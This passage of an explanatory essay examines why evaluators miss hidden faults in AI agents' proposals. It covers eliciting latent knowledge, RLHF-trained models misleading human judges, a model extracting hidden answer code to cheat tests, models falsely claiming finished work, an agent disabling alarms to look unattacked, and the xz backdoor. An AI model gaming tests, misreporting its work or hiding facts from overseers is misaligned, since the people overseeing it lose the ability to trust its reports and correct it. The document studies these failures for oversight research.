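- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

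They give the same answers whenever people judge the video correctly, but differ when the video would fool people, which is when the evaluator needs the reporter most. If people make mistakes while labelling the training cases, the human simulator fits the labels better because it reproduces those mistakes.

More cameras would make tampering harder, and Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent sensors. But they don't want to rely on this, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool all the sensors. They also think it would be dangerous to depend on an AI system that is searching for ways to fool its owners, even if the extra cameras usually caught it.

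### Latent knowledge in 2025 and 2026

Christiano, Cotra and Xu worked on the problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which invited outsiders to suggest solutions, called the problem unsolved in the worst case. For every training method they had thought of, the researchers could describe a situation in which it would fail. In ARC's follow-up, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, Christiano used the vault example again and looked for ways to distinguish a prediction that the diamond will stay from a prediction that it will only appear to stay.

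Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned part of the difficulty into a theorem. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. An agent that relies on a broken wind gauge without knowing it can honestly give a false answer. They prove two results about agents that always find the highest-scoring behaviour:

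- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn their pattern, the agent will give the evaluator's answers instead of its own.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent, unless the method favours honest agents over others that score equally well.

Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and gets every label right. An agent trained on these labels may learn to predict either whether code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

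The result about perfect labels shows only that training may go wrong, not how often. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of an AI system instead of relying on its answers alone. On the other hand, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the people questioning it describe the world with the same variables. An AI system might think in terms that don't correspond to anything people ask about, which would make honest reporting harder even to define.

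Giving the evaluator the agent's data doesn't always help. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its operator everything its laser scanner records. The operator can't interpret the data, so only the drone can tell how large the objects around it are.

Researchers have had some success in finding latent knowledge inside language models. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), earlier experiments recovered correct answers from a model's internal activity even when its output was wrong. *MechELK* (2026) reports that its method for finding and drawing out such knowledge succeeded in 78.3% of cases in which the model's answer was incorrect or evasive. The method's developers produced that figure themselves, and even at that rate the method would miss more than a fifth of those cases. Researchers also need to know the right answers to calculate a success rate, and an evaluator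 facing a hidden fact doesn't know them.

Another approach, described in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), is to tell the model during training how good the oversight is, so that people can later ask it to answer as if an ideal evaluator were checking. But no ideal evaluator takes part in the training, so this works only if the model extrapolates correctly from the imperfect ones.

### Hiding a fact and leaving it out

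An agent can keep a fact from the evaluator without trying to hide it. Lang and colleagues call an agent's behaviour deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth. The assistant that suppresses errors fits this description even if it has no information about what the evaluator believes. Training has only reinforced a command that led to higher scores. Other researchers reserve the word "deceptive" for agents that intend to mislead. Some of them worry about deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case in which an AI system pretends to share people's goals while planning to take control from them.

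In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to conceal what they knew. One model, for example, learned to write replies that fit a female user but to deny knowing the user's gender when asked. The most effective way to reveal such secrets was to write the beginning of a reply and let the model continue it. These models learned to deny what they knew because the researchers rewarded denial, whereas the human simulator in the vault example gives false answers without ever having been rewarded for one.

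Suppose two suppliers offer the city updates with the same dosing fault. Engineers at the first firm know about the fault and leave it out of their report. The second firm has test records that show the fault, but nobody there has mentioned them because the city has always approved updates without asking for such records. Both updates are worth −2,685 million litres, so the evaluator should reject both if it learns of the fault.

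The difference matters when the evaluator tries to find the fault. If the city asks for all test records, the firm that merely left them out will send them, while the firm hiding the fault may send false ones. If the city adds a new test, the first firm will probably fix whatever the test reveals, and the second may look for a fault that the test misses.

An AI system trained on people's scores may give false answers, like the dishonest firm, even though it has no plan to deceive, like the honest one. If its reporter is a human simulator, asking more questions won't help, because the reporter will answer as the evaluator would. More training on cases that people already judge correctly won't help either, because its answers to those are already right.

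## What have experiments found about evaluators who know what they want?

Researchers can study evaluators who know the goal by giving them a written standard in advance, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or a shopper's stated requirement. If an evaluator still gives the wrong verdict, unclear values can't be the reason. Most of these experiments concern AI systems, because training them takes thousands of verdicts and consistent mistakes in them affect what the systems learn.

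### Rating advice before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers. For example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and can choose from three. The chatbot sees a table of their features and prices, but the shopper has to ask the chatbot for this information. Buying a television without 8K scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. Buying one with 8K scores the price of the cheapest 8K television divided by the price paid, so the cheapest scores 1 and one at twice that price scores 0.5.

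The experiment compared two ways of training the chatbot. In the usual method, the evaluator rates the conversation as soon as the shopper has decided, and so has to predict how the purchase will turn out. In the alternative, called hindsight simulation, a language model first simulates the outcome, such as the buyer discovering that the television lacks 8K. The evaluator then rates the conversation knowing the outcome. A language model also played the evaluator, because training needed 10,000 comparisons for each task.

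With foresight ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' real benefit fell below zero. One chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K when none of them did. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to go shopping in the simulated store, half with each kind of chatbot:

| Average result | Chatbot trained on foresight | Chatbot trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction just after deciding (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
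| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

On average, the first chatbot's customers would have been better off buying nothing. They knew exactly what they needed, yet they were as satisfied as the other group just after making their decision.

Hindsight helps because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the shopper, so the chatbot gains nothing by making the shopper too optimistic. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation contains mistakes. But their simulation only had to reveal whether a product had a given feature. At the water plant, someone would have to simulate a whole year, and training could favour updates whose faults the simulator doesn't simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of events will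 need more elaborate methods.

### Three minutes for an answer, ten for a program

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports how training a model on human approval, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), affects people's ability to catch its mistakes. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage. The model had picked one of two possible answers and argued for it. In another, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

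The evaluators judged each model before and after training, without knowing which version they were seeing. The training based its rewards on stand-ins for human approval. For the reading task, these were models that predicted human ratings, either of similar answers or of chatbot replies in general. For the programming task, the stand-in was whether a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, since programmers in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

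| Task and source of approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | All verdicts that were wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Reading, ratings of chatbots in general | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

The models hardly improved at either task. In the first row, the readers did worse than a coin toss. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read, and some passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator had written. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so they hadn't become lazier.

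Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined this experiment's code and dispute what the experiment shows. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the training software cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the model assigning the rewards wasn't given the passages. The trained model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer and wasn't rewarded for finding it, so it could only learn to argue better.

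They repeated the training for the second row of the table with a newer model, full passages and a few other changes. The share of correct answers rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original model's share had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the other two experiments or show any of the new answers to people. The software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

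*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check long articles either. They also say that common training software often cuts texts short.

The dispute doesn't change the human results for the models that people judged. Evaluators who had an answer to look for and money at stake accepted more wrong answers. But the experiment is now weak evidence that ordinary training produces such models. It is better evidence about training in which whoever assigns the rewards can't see whether an answer is right. An evaluator is in the same position when the agent knows a fact that is hidden from the evaluator.

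### Tests that reject correct work

The programmers in the pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 tests for each program. An evaluator could instead use a large set of tests that experts have checked in advance. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for AI programmers, was an attempt to provide one. It contains 500 problems from real software projects. A model receives a description of a bug and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. Before OpenAI released the set in 2024, engineers reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three engineers assigned to each, to remove those with bad tests or unclear descriptions.

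OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that one of the company's models had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%), so at least 16% of the full set was still flawed after the first review.

Most of the flaws were of two kinds. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", which wasn't in the description, so a correct program that gave the function another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description didn't specify. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

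A model could also pass because it had memorized part of the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible to solve from the description. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it had memorized the name of a required setting from the software's release notes. OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce parts of some problems or their official solutions.

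OpenAI selected problems that a model had trouble solving, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct work. Tests that accept faulty work would mostly turn up among the problems that models pass, so the audit gives little evidence of how common those are. OpenAI's own models also compete on the benchmark, although Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, now labels it "Flawed" too on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and the company has since audited that benchmark as well.

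Everyone involved in these benchmarks agrees that the code should fix the bug. The tests are a substitute for that goal, and experts needed several rounds of review to find where passing the tests differs from fixing the bug.

### One model, three scores

Evaluators also have to decide how to treat a pass obtained by cheating. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, faced this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR reports results as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

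METR counts it as cheating if a model improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts:

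| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as failures is reasonable for an evaluator deciding whether to accept the work, because a stolen answer isn't a solution. But someone measuring the model's capabilities still doesn't know whether it could have done the task honestly. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and therefore the result.

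### Help from AI systems

A second AI system might help if people miss errors and fixed tests contain them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from the company's Gemini models. Raters recruited online judged whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers compared their verdicts with labels from more careful raters. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI fact-checker with a search engine.

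The AI fact-checker was much less reliable on the 280 sentences it was least sure about. It got 60.5% of them right, while a majority vote of the human raters got 71.3%. Using the human verdicts for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when the raters could see the evidence the AI had found but not its conclusion. When they also saw its verdict and confidence, they trusted it too much. Once the raters had more practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance made them less accurate.

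Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found smaller gains on a wider range of questions, including science, long documents and the detection of deception. Combining human and AI answers according to confidence gave the right answer 69.3% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the AI model alone. The AI model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

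Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least confident. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, but the model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question out of the 122 tested. People's accuracy improved by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestion was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, and the second improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. The help mostly passed on the model's correct answers, but an evaluator also needs help noticing its mistakes. Another method, which split each question into parts and asked people about the parts the model was unsure of, didn't improve their accuracy on three tests of spotting deception.

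Other trials have had similar results. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on two studies of human judges, also concludes that people are hard to help when they can see the output of an AI system that is usually right. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the record as mixed. CriticGPT, a model that points out errors in code, made individual people better at the task, but people and model together did no better than the model alone. Debates between AI systems helped mainly when the debaters knew something the judge didn't.

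Accuracy figures count missed errors and false alarms equally, but one can do much more harm than the other. At the water plant, leaving aside the security hole, installing a faulty update loses 2,685 million litres, while refusing a sound one gives up 315 million. Suppose that 5% of updates are faulty, and that an AI critic flags 90% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. If the city refuses every flagged update, it gains an average of 226 million litres per proposal, compared with 165 million if it accepts everything, even though only about one flag in five is correct. But if the critic flagged more than about 40% of sound updates, the city would do better to ignore it. The city could also require the critic to produce an input that triggers the fault. This would remove most false alarms, but the city would also dismiss warnings about real faults that the critic can't demonstrate.

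### Experts who had already done the work

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave each of the research questions from two unpublished papers to an AI agent, with six days and $3,000 to spend on the AI model. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would grade a conference submission. They were unusually well-informed evaluators because they had spent months on the same questions, so they knew which approaches were promising and what good evidence would look like.

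The graders rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents handled all the engineering without help, but drew sweeping conclusions from small, hand-picked datasets. Kirgis and colleagues tried a different model on one of the questions, and it failed in much the same ways. The graders knew that AI systems had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, but Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers unambiguously poor.

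The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers. A copy of the model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision. Its reviews mixed many of the faults that the experts later considered most serious with numerous minor complaints, and the agents gave them all similar weight. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents relied on that verdict too much.

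Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. The result therefore doesn't show that AI reviewers can recognise bad research. Kirgis and colleagues would have needed some good papers to measure false alarms.

Ordinary conference reviewers are less consistent than this kind of expert is meant to be. Leike uses the NeurIPS experiments as evidence that evaluation is easy, but according to Kirgis and colleagues, the same experiments also imply that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The committees can still agree on most papers overall, because they reject most of them. But expert grading takes days per paper, which is why the study covered only two.

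### Short tasks with an answer key

These experiments probably make the evaluator's job look harder than it is in some ways, because people had only three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, whereas a city could give its engineers three months. They probably also make it look easier in other ways, because a question about a passage has an answer somewhere in the text, while the consequences of an update depend on what happens over the coming year. Even METR's tasks are mostly short. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 are designed to take 16 hours or more.

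As in the tests of latent knowledge, the experimenters had to know the right answers to count the mistakes, so the error rates they measured may not hold for proposals whose value nobody can work out. Of these studies, only the one by Liang and colleagues scored what people gained from a decision, and its shoppers weren't spending their own money on real televisions.

Measuring the effects of real decisions would require large studies. Suppose researchers wanted to confirm that updates like the one at the water plant, with a 5% chance of a dosing fault, are worth 165 million litres on average. Suppose also that weather and breakdowns make each plant's yearly total vary with a standard deviation of 1,000 million litres, under 3% of what the plant delivers. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual level of statistical significance, they would need to follow about 700 plants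 with such an update and 700 without one for a year.

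## Is the evaluator in the position of a defender facing an attacker?

Most of the errors that evaluators missed in these experiments had not been hidden on purpose. An evaluator who also has to worry about deliberately hidden harm may seem to be in the position of someone defending a computer network. People in computer security often say that an attacker needs only one hole, so a defender has to close them all. If the same is true of proposals, an evaluator could know exactly what they want, check almost every part of a proposal and still approve a disastrous one.

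### Paddy and Brian

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) illustrates the saying with two imaginary testers. Paddy works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer to get a list of informers. Brian works for the army and has to find the computer's bugs before Paddy does. The computer runs a large product such as Windows 2000, which has a million bugs. A tester would need a billion hours, on average, to find any particular bug.

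With a million bugs to find, testing turns up a new one about every 1,000 hours. Paddy can test for only 1,000 hours a year, so he finds about one bug. Brian benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year, so he finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total. Although he tests 10,000 times as much as Paddy, there is still a 99% chance that he doesn't know about Paddy's bug. Anderson says that Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of having found Paddy's, but this doesn't follow from the other figures.

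Waiting doesn't help Brian much. After ten years he has found about 9.5% of the bugs, and Paddy has found ten. The chance that Brian knows all ten is less than one in ten billion. If he had 100 million hours a year, which is roughly what Anderson's printed results require, the chance would still be about 1%. The corrected figures therefore support Anderson's conclusion that "the men in white hats have to defend everywhere" even more strongly than the printed ones do.

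Anderson considers three ways to escape this conclusion:

- Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. Paddy then needs 100,000 hours to find a useful one, so he has to recruit about 100 volunteers. That is still far less work than Brian has to do.
- A single fix may remove many bugs. If half of the critical ones are of the same type, a new compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, might eliminate them all.
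- Designers could make the security-critical part of the system so small that testers can find all its bugs. Anderson doubted that this would happen soon, because it would make applications harder to write and so make the product less attractive to developers.

### Where a plan can do harm

A complicated plan, like the Windows operating system, has many places where something can go wrong. The evaluator seems to have to make sure every one is safe, because an agent that wants to cause harm needs only one that the evaluator overlooks.

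An evaluator who judges net value doesn't have to find every flaw. Leaving aside the security hole, the update at the water plant is worth 315 million litres if it has no dosing fault, so even 300 flaws that each waste a million litres wouldn't change the verdict. The evaluator mainly has to rule out flaws in the parts of the code where one could lose hundreds of millions of litres. If only a small part of the code can affect the chlorine dose, the evaluator has the small critical part that Anderson thought Brian was unlikely to get.

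When the engineers checked nine of the update's ten parts, the value of a clean result depended on whether a fault was equally likely to be in any part. The same is true if they check 99% of the code. A randomly placed fault escapes only 1% of the time, but a malicious supplier who knows which 1% the engineers skip will put the fault there, so checking the other 99% protects them no better than checking nothing.

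The evaluator is therefore in Brian's position, or a worse one, when flaws are more common in places nobody checks. Malice can concentrate flaws there, but so can any process that rewards proposals for getting approved.

### The overseer who sees every bit

Christiano returned to informed oversight in a later article, using the example of an agent that defends a computer system from attackers. The overseer can watch every bit that enters or leaves the system and still learn almost nothing, because a harmless-looking sequence of bits can do great damage. Christiano argues that to discourage the agent from causing trouble, the overseer must be able to detect any trouble the agent causes deliberately. Even a small gap in the overseer's understanding can hide an attack.

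The agent in this example doesn't need to start with a malicious goal. Suppose the owner gives it a high score whenever it looks as if nobody has attacked the system. The agent then searches for actions that will leave the owner believing there was no attack, such as disabling the alarms.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, asked why the overseer couldn't give a low score to any action they didn't understand, or ask the agent for an explanation. Christiano answered that some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and the overseer would lose the benefit of those. He also doubted that "actions we understand" was a clear category, since every action has many consequences that people understand and many that they don't. On asking for explanations, he said that the overseer sometimes needs help to see why an action is bad.

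Wei Dai then suggested that overseers could score each action as if they had thought of it themselves. They would sometimes approve actions with unforeseen bad effects, but people have the same problem when they make their own decisions. Christiano replied that people who make a sophisticated decision usually understand why it works. He said the exception is people who find a plan with a very powerful search, which is dangerous for the same reason.

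Another participant in the discussion imagined an agent that searches through all possible plans for one that serves a malicious goal, looks good to the overseer and has an ordinary explanation. The participant compared this to lobbying and spy films. Wei Dai objected that lobbyists and spies have advantages that the agent would lack. A lobbyist knows details that the politician doesn't and has more time to think about the issue. A counterintelligence officer sees little of what the spy does and has many other suspects to watch. In the training scheme under discussion, by contrast, the overseer sees everything the agent sees and has more computing power. The other participant agreed that the parallel was imperfect, and was unsure what would happen with an overseer more powerful than the agent.

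Wei Dai's objection is a good one for that scheme, but few evaluators have those advantages. The supplier has worked on the update for months and the city may have a week to evaluate it, so the city's position is closer to the politician's. More computing power may not be enough either, since the agent in Christiano's oracle model can keep a secret from an evaluator that is a million times as fast as the agent.

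### The xz backdoor

The best-known recent case of a hidden harmful change is the backdoor in xz Utils, a free set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin, a volunteer, had maintained the tools for many years. Starting in 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful improvements, while other accounts complained about slow progress and urged Collin to share the work. Jia Tan became a second maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version containing the backdoor. On some systems, it would have let anyone with a secret key take control of the machine over the internet. Several Linux distributions, which collect and test software for their users, included the new version in their development editions.

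All of these people knew they wanted compression software that worked and didn't let intruders in, and they would have rejected the release at once if they had known what it did. Whoever wrote the backdoor had put it where reviewers seldom looked.

In March 2024 Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was running speed tests and noticed that logins to his machine were about half a second slower than usual and used too much processor time. He traced the problem to the backdoor in xz and published his findings on 29 March, before the new version had reached the stable editions of most distributions. The distributions withdrew it within days.

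The case supports the comparison with attackers in one way, since it shows that an evaluator who relies on a record can be deceived. Thirty installations without a fault are good evidence about an honest supplier, but Jia Tan built up a good record to get the backdoor accepted. The case also shows that an attacker may need more than one weakness. The attack needed Collin's trust, a release, acceptance by the distributions and then a long period without detection, and it failed at the last of these. But Freund wasn't looking for a backdoor when he found it, and nobody knows how many similar changes have gone unnoticed.

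### Selection instead of an attacker

An evaluator can face the same difficulty when nobody intends harm. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers plans to let AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. It argues that this research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if the agents aren't scheming, which it defines as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.

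One of their reasons is optimisation pressure. Training on human feedback rewards research that looks correct to human judges. The agent learns to avoid errors that judges notice, because those lower its score, but it has no reason to avoid errors they miss. The errors that remain therefore tend to be the ones judges are least likely to catch.

In a simple model of this, the water plant's supplier writes updates with an AI system, and 10% of them are faulty at first. 95% of the faults are obvious, and the city's reviewer catches 99% of those. The other 5% are subtle, and the reviewer catches only 10% of them. Sound updates always pass. After each round of training, the system produces each type of update in proportion to how many of that type passed in the previous round.

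| Rounds of training | Updates with a fault | Faults that the reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 10% |

After the training, the reviewer catches a much smaller share of the faults, even though the reviewer hasn't changed. But the city is better off, because there are far fewer faults to catch. A malicious supplier would have kept the number of faults high and made them all subtle.

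The result is worse if flawed work is more likely to pass than sound work. Suppose that honest reports mention doubts, so the reviewer accepts only 80% of sound updates but 90% of subtly faulty ones. The faulty share falls to about 0.7% in the first two rounds, as the obvious faults disappear, but then grows with every round. After 26 rounds it passes 10.5%, above which accepting an update loses water on average. After 50 rounds, two thirds of the updates are faulty. Missing some faults is therefore not enough to make selection act like an attacker. The reviewer must also accept faulty updates at a higher rate than sound ones.

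Wei Dai had described a similar danger in an earlier discussion. Training might reward an agent for a way of thinking that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement, even though the agent is thinking about something unrelated. An overseer who searched the agent's thoughts for a plan to deceive wouldn't find one. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, replied that training changes a system slowly, so an overseer who checks it regularly should be able to catch the problem early. Wei Dai was less confident that future training methods would be so gradual, and thought that even an unintelligent process would find every weakness with enough computing power.

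Bowkis and colleagues give two further reasons why errors in AI research may be hard to catch. The first is that AI agents make mistakes people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can see what the test is about. The second is that agents with the same training data and methods tend to make the same mistakes. If ten studies each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if the studies share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong could be 5%. A reviewer who checked each study separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

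The paper makes an argument and doesn't measure experimentally where errors end up, but it does cite figures from AI developers. When given impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. Bowkis and colleagues admit that many such errors are still relatively easy to catch. For instance, the experts who graded two AI-written papers for Kirgis and colleagues easily rejected them. The concern is about harder tasks, which have no clear criteria and on which people's judgement is systematically flawed.

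With a known utility function, people would have a criterion for judging outcomes, but they could still be systematically wrong about which outcomes a plan leads to. Where a good measure exists, selecting for it is much less dangerous. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on AI agents that worked on ten known faults in AI models. It limits its conclusions to tasks that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and says they may not apply to open-ended research.

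### What an evaluator can do that Brian can't

Brian has to defend a system that is already running, and the army can't switch off all its computers just because one of them might have a bug. An evaluator, however, can refuse an update merely because its safety is in doubt, so the agent has to provide evidence that the update is safe. Anderson describes how much the burden of proof can matter in disputes over cash machines. American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was mistaken or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they had a reason to spend the money well.

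However, the city loses 315 million litres each time it refuses a sound update. If the old software has a hole that an intruder might use, refusing also leaves it open, which puts the evaluator in Brian's position after all.

The evaluator also moves second, so it can decide what to check after the agent has submitted the plan. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance that the malicious supplier has planted a fault. If the engineers choose which parts of the code to check at random, the supplier can't know where to put the fault. A clean check of a random 54% of the code is then enough to make the net value positive, whereas a check of a predictable 99% was worthless. This assumes that the engineers would recognise the fault if they looked in the right place, so choosing at random doesn't help with code that nobody can understand.

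An evaluator can often ask for a simpler plan too. The city could request an update that changes only the pump schedule, not the chlorine dose. It would then have much less code to check for the worst faults, though it might lose some of the benefits.

Finally, the saying about one hole doesn't fit an attack that needs many steps, because the defender may only have to catch one. If an attack takes seven steps and the defender has a 20% chance of noticing each, the attack fails 79% of the time. At the water plant, a fault might have to get past a code review, a month on a spare controller and an independent chlorine meter. If each check misses 20% of faults, all three miss only 0.8%.

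That figure is right only if the three checks miss different faults. A fault that appears only in summer could get through both the code review and a test in March, leaving the chlorine meter as the only protection. A supplier who knew about the checks would look for a fault that could pass all three. Training on updates that pass could produce such a fault by accident.

### When the defence wins

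Even in computer security, scholars have not reached a consensus that attackers have the advantage, though they lean towards that view, according to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). Rebecca Slayton, in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), names three factors that reduce this advantage. The value of an operation matters as well as its cost to each side, the skill of the organisations involved makes a large difference, and attackers lose some of their advantage when they target physical infrastructure instead of information networks. Her example is Stuxnet, malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

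In a policy brief of the same year, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) adds that attack and defence both become easier as organisations get better at managing complex technology. The Belfer Center, which published the brief, says the belief that attackers dominate doesn't rest on any clear definition or measurement of the balance between attack and defence. A reviewer in a scholarly roundtable organised by ISSF, a forum on international security, summarised her as claiming that some kinds of attack have an advantage over some kinds of defence.

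The water plant's evaluator has an advantage because the target is physical. Paddy wants information, so the harm is done as soon as he has copied the list. Someone who wants to spoil a month's water has to keep the chlorine dose wrong for weeks, and in that time a meter or laboratory test may show the error, or a resident may notice it. An evaluator can count on this advantage only when the harm is slow and visible.

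The balance can also change as both sides invest more. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in 2019 that such joint increases can favour attackers at first and defenders later. Anderson's example follows this pattern if Brian fixes every bug he finds. The table multiplies both men's testing time by the same factor.

| Testing by both sides in a year | Bugs that Paddy finds | Those that Brian has missed |
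|---|---|---|
| Anderson's figures | 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | 0.05 |

While Paddy and Brian each find only a small share of the bugs, they rarely find the same ones, so extra testing helps Paddy. Once Brian can find nearly all of them, Paddy has almost nothing left to use. But Brian also has to get the bugs fixed, and Anderson jokes that Microsoft would have started ignoring Brian's reports long before then.

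AI systems that search for software flaws could provide this much extra testing. In August 2025, at the final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, such systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Attackers also use AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Neither result shows which side gains more. In Anderson's example, that depends on whether both sides get the new tools. If only Paddy tests 1,000 times as much, he finds 1,000 bugs, and Brian has missed 990 of them.

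An evaluator may not reach the favourable end of the table even with good tools. Defenders can test widely used software for years and repair it after an attack, while the city may have only one week to judge the update and cannot undo a month of unsafe water. The table also assumes that every bug is equally hard to find. Suppose instead that 1% of the bugs take 100 times as long to find as the rest. If both sides do 10,000 times as much testing as in Anderson's example, Brian finds all the ordinary bugs, but Paddy again has about a 31% chance of finding a bug that Brian has missed. The hard bugs also become more common relative to the others when an agent learns from which of its proposals get approved.

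## Can the evaluator get the hidden facts out of the agents?

Searching an update for faults is slow, and the supplier may already know where they are. The evaluator could try to give the supplier an incentive to reveal what it knows, or bring in a second agent who gains by revealing it. Economists and alignment researchers have proposed several ways to do this.

### Treating silence as bad news

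In *Good News and Bad News* (1981), the economist Paul Milgrom described a salesman who knows several facts about a product and earns more commission the more he sells. He can report or conceal any of the facts but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or the law forbids false advertising. He can also be vague, for example by claiming that the product "meets or exceeds" some standard.

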